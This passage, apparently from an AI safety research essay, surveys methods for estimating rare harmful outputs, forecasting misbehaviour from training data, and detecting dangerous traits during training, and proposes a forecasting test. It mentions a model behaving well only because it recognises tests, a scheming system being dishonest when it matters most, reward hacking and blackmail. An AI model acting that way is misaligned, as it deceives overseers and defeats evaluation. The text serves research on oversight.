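Ordinary tests can miss failures that are far more common than this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. The ranking of models by safety also changed with the number of samples.

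They used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model would take. They sampled answers from a copy of the model steered towards unsafe answers, then corrected for the steering. If the copy is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain harmful answer, each sample of that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. However, harmless changes in a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

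Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed this by forecasting how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set is to produce the bad behaviour. They found that if p is that probability, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the factor is 0.75, and the riskiest of 1,000 requests produces the behaviour about once in 400 tries, so that −log p is 6. For 100,000 requests, −log p would be 6 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.4, or about once in 29 tries. In their tests of dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

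These methods could be useful to auditors now, but almost nothing in them comes from a theory of training. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests. A model that behaves well because it recognises tests would break that assumption. ARC's calculations from a model's weights would avoid this problem, but so far they work mainly on random networks.

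Theorists who study debate and similar methods face a similar gap. Some of their proofs would guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand and the system makes a million decisions, the guarantee permits 1,000 dishonest ones, and a scheming system could choose to be dishonest when it matters most. UK AISI asks whether overseers could judge a system's candidate actions before it carries out any of them, and whether they could restrict what it can do in the cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

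Theorists would have to derive an upper bound on a trained model's failure rate that holds even on inputs chosen by an adversary. The bound would also have to be low enough to be useful, unlike the vacuous bounds of classical learning theory. Red-teamers could then test it by trying to make the model fail more often than the bound allows.

### Warnings before behaviour changes

Developmental interpretability was meant to let developers stop a training run when a dangerous trait began to form. To do that, they need a measurement that takes little compute and changes before the model's behaviour does. UK AISI also raises the open question of how little developers would need to record during training for someone to work out afterwards when a hidden goal had formed.

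The mouse experiment hints that such measurements are possible. During the last stage, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, but the estimate of λ gradually fell in every run. Elliott and colleagues think that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. So a network can reorganise itself without visibly changing its behaviour, and measuring its geometry can detect this.

That is still far from a warning, because the large rises in λ came at about the same time as the changes in behaviour. The paper gives no evidence that they came earlier, and the slow fall later didn't precede anything bad. Persona vectors are another candidate for a warning sign, but someone has to know which trait to look for.

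UK AISI makes a more specific proposal, which is to train two reward models on different features of the same answers. If the two suddenly began to push the model being scored in different directions, that model might have found a trick that raises one score without improving the answer. This would take fairly few resources to try, but it would miss tricks that raise both scores.

False alarms could make even an accurate measurement useless. Suppose developers check a run 1,000 times, and a dangerous change happens at one of those checks. An alarm that catches 90% of such changes and goes off wrongly at 1% of the other checks would produce about ten false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

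Researchers should also compare any new measurement with better tests of behaviour. If the probability of blackmail rises during training from one in a million to one in 10,000 and then to one in 100, a test with 100 samples will probably detect only the last stage. The method of Angell and colleagues might detect the middle stage without any theory of training. A theorist could claim success by setting an alarm threshold in advance, then warning of changes in other people's training runs before the best behavioural tests detect them. The method would also need to produce few false alarms and cost a small fraction of what training costs.

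### From prediction to intervention

Even a good forecast may not tell developers what to do. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly simple rule for how bad behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on data such as unsafe medical advice. They then compared how often each model gave unsafe answers about medicine and about other subjects, such as home repairs. After converting each rate to a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2), they found that the points lay close to a straight line:

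position for home repairs ≈ α + β × position for medicine

Models from different families often fell on nearly the same line. When the researchers fitted the lines without one of the models and used them to predict that model's results, the median R² (where 1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

This is partly bad news for developers, because changing the learning rate, the penalty on large weights or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. The bad behaviour spread less only if the model also learned less of what it was trained on. The choice of which layers to train made more difference. For home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope β of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. With an invented α of −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 98% of the time would give unsafe repair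 advice 78% of the time with the steeper slope and 59% with the shallower one.

Nobody knows why this works. Adding an "unsafe" direction to a model's activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, which doesn't match the pattern for training. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. A developer who wanted to contain a third trait would have to test whether training only the late layers helps.

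Filtering the training data is another way to intervene. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a system that reads a dataset and forecasts which kinds of misbehaviour training on it will cause. When they used it to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

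UK AISI calls the general solution a "data distribution compiler", which would turn a description of a desired behaviour into training data that produce it. Patterning is a first attempt at one, though only for behaviour that researchers can already measure.

For a convincing success, someone other than the theorist would first write a specification. The theorist would design the training data, and the trained model would have to meet the specification in tests the theorist hadn't seen. It would also have to do better than a model developed with the same effort by trial and error, because otherwise the theory would be unnecessary.

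### A test that a theory could fail

One experiment could show whether a theory has begun to close these gaps. The rules below are hypothetical, but Chen and colleagues have already built much of what the experiment requires. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given kind of misbehaviour.

They also provide a baseline. When asked for forecasts directly, the best frontier model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues' system scored 0.80 by combining an AI auditor's rating of the dataset with how common the misbehaviour usually is and how often the untrained model already shows it. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, was 0.134. Always answering 22%, the share of cases in which misbehaviour rose, would have scored about 0.17.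 This leaves plenty of room for a theory to do better.

The test would have five steps:

1. An independent team chooses an open model, 30 new fine-tuning datasets and ten behaviours that don't appear in them. It plans to train on all 30 datasets in the usual way, and on ten of them a second time with only the last three layers changing. That makes 40 runs and 400 questions.
2. Before any training, the theorists publish a probability for each question that the behaviour will increase by more than it does after harmless fine-tuning. They also state how large a change in the data their theory can handle.
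3. The team publishes forecasts from the baseline. For the ten repeated datasets, it adds the rule of thumb that training only late layers reduces spread.
4. The team trains the models several times each, with different random seeds.
5. Graders who haven't seen the forecasts judge the models' answers in open conversation, since multiple-choice results may not carry over.

Suppose a theory is used to predict whether training a model on flattering investment advice will make it give more unsafe medical advice. The theory gives a probability of 0.8 and the baseline gives 0.4. If unsafe advice increases, the squared error is 0.04 for the theory and 0.36 for the baseline. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.64 and 0.16. Over many such questions, the theory has the lower average error if the behaviour increases more than 60% of the time.

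Present methods are better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase than by how much, so asking only about the direction is a fairly easy test to pass. For example, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted a rate of 23% for a hidden behaviour in one case, when the actual rate was 63%. Searches for keywords or related meanings predicted nothing in that case. In one comparison, the method used less than a fifth of the computing time of actual fine-tuning.

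A clearly lower Brier score than the baseline's would count in favour of the theory. The improvement would have to hold when any few datasets are left out, because the ten questions about each run are closely related and 400 such questions provide much less evidence than 400 independent tests. The repeated datasets would provide the strongest evidence, because a forecaster who only reads the data must give the same answer for both runs, and the rule of thumb always predicts the same direction. A theory that identified the exceptions in advance (sycophancy would have been one) would contain information about training that both of these methods lack.

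A tie would suggest that the theory, even if true, adds nothing practical beyond reading the data. A clear loss on datasets within the theorists' stated range would count against the theory itself, especially if they had confidently predicted the wrong direction. If the theory failed only outside that range, it might still be correct, but developers couldn't use it for changes as large as the ones they make. If the theorists couldn't produce probabilities, the theory would still be at step 1.
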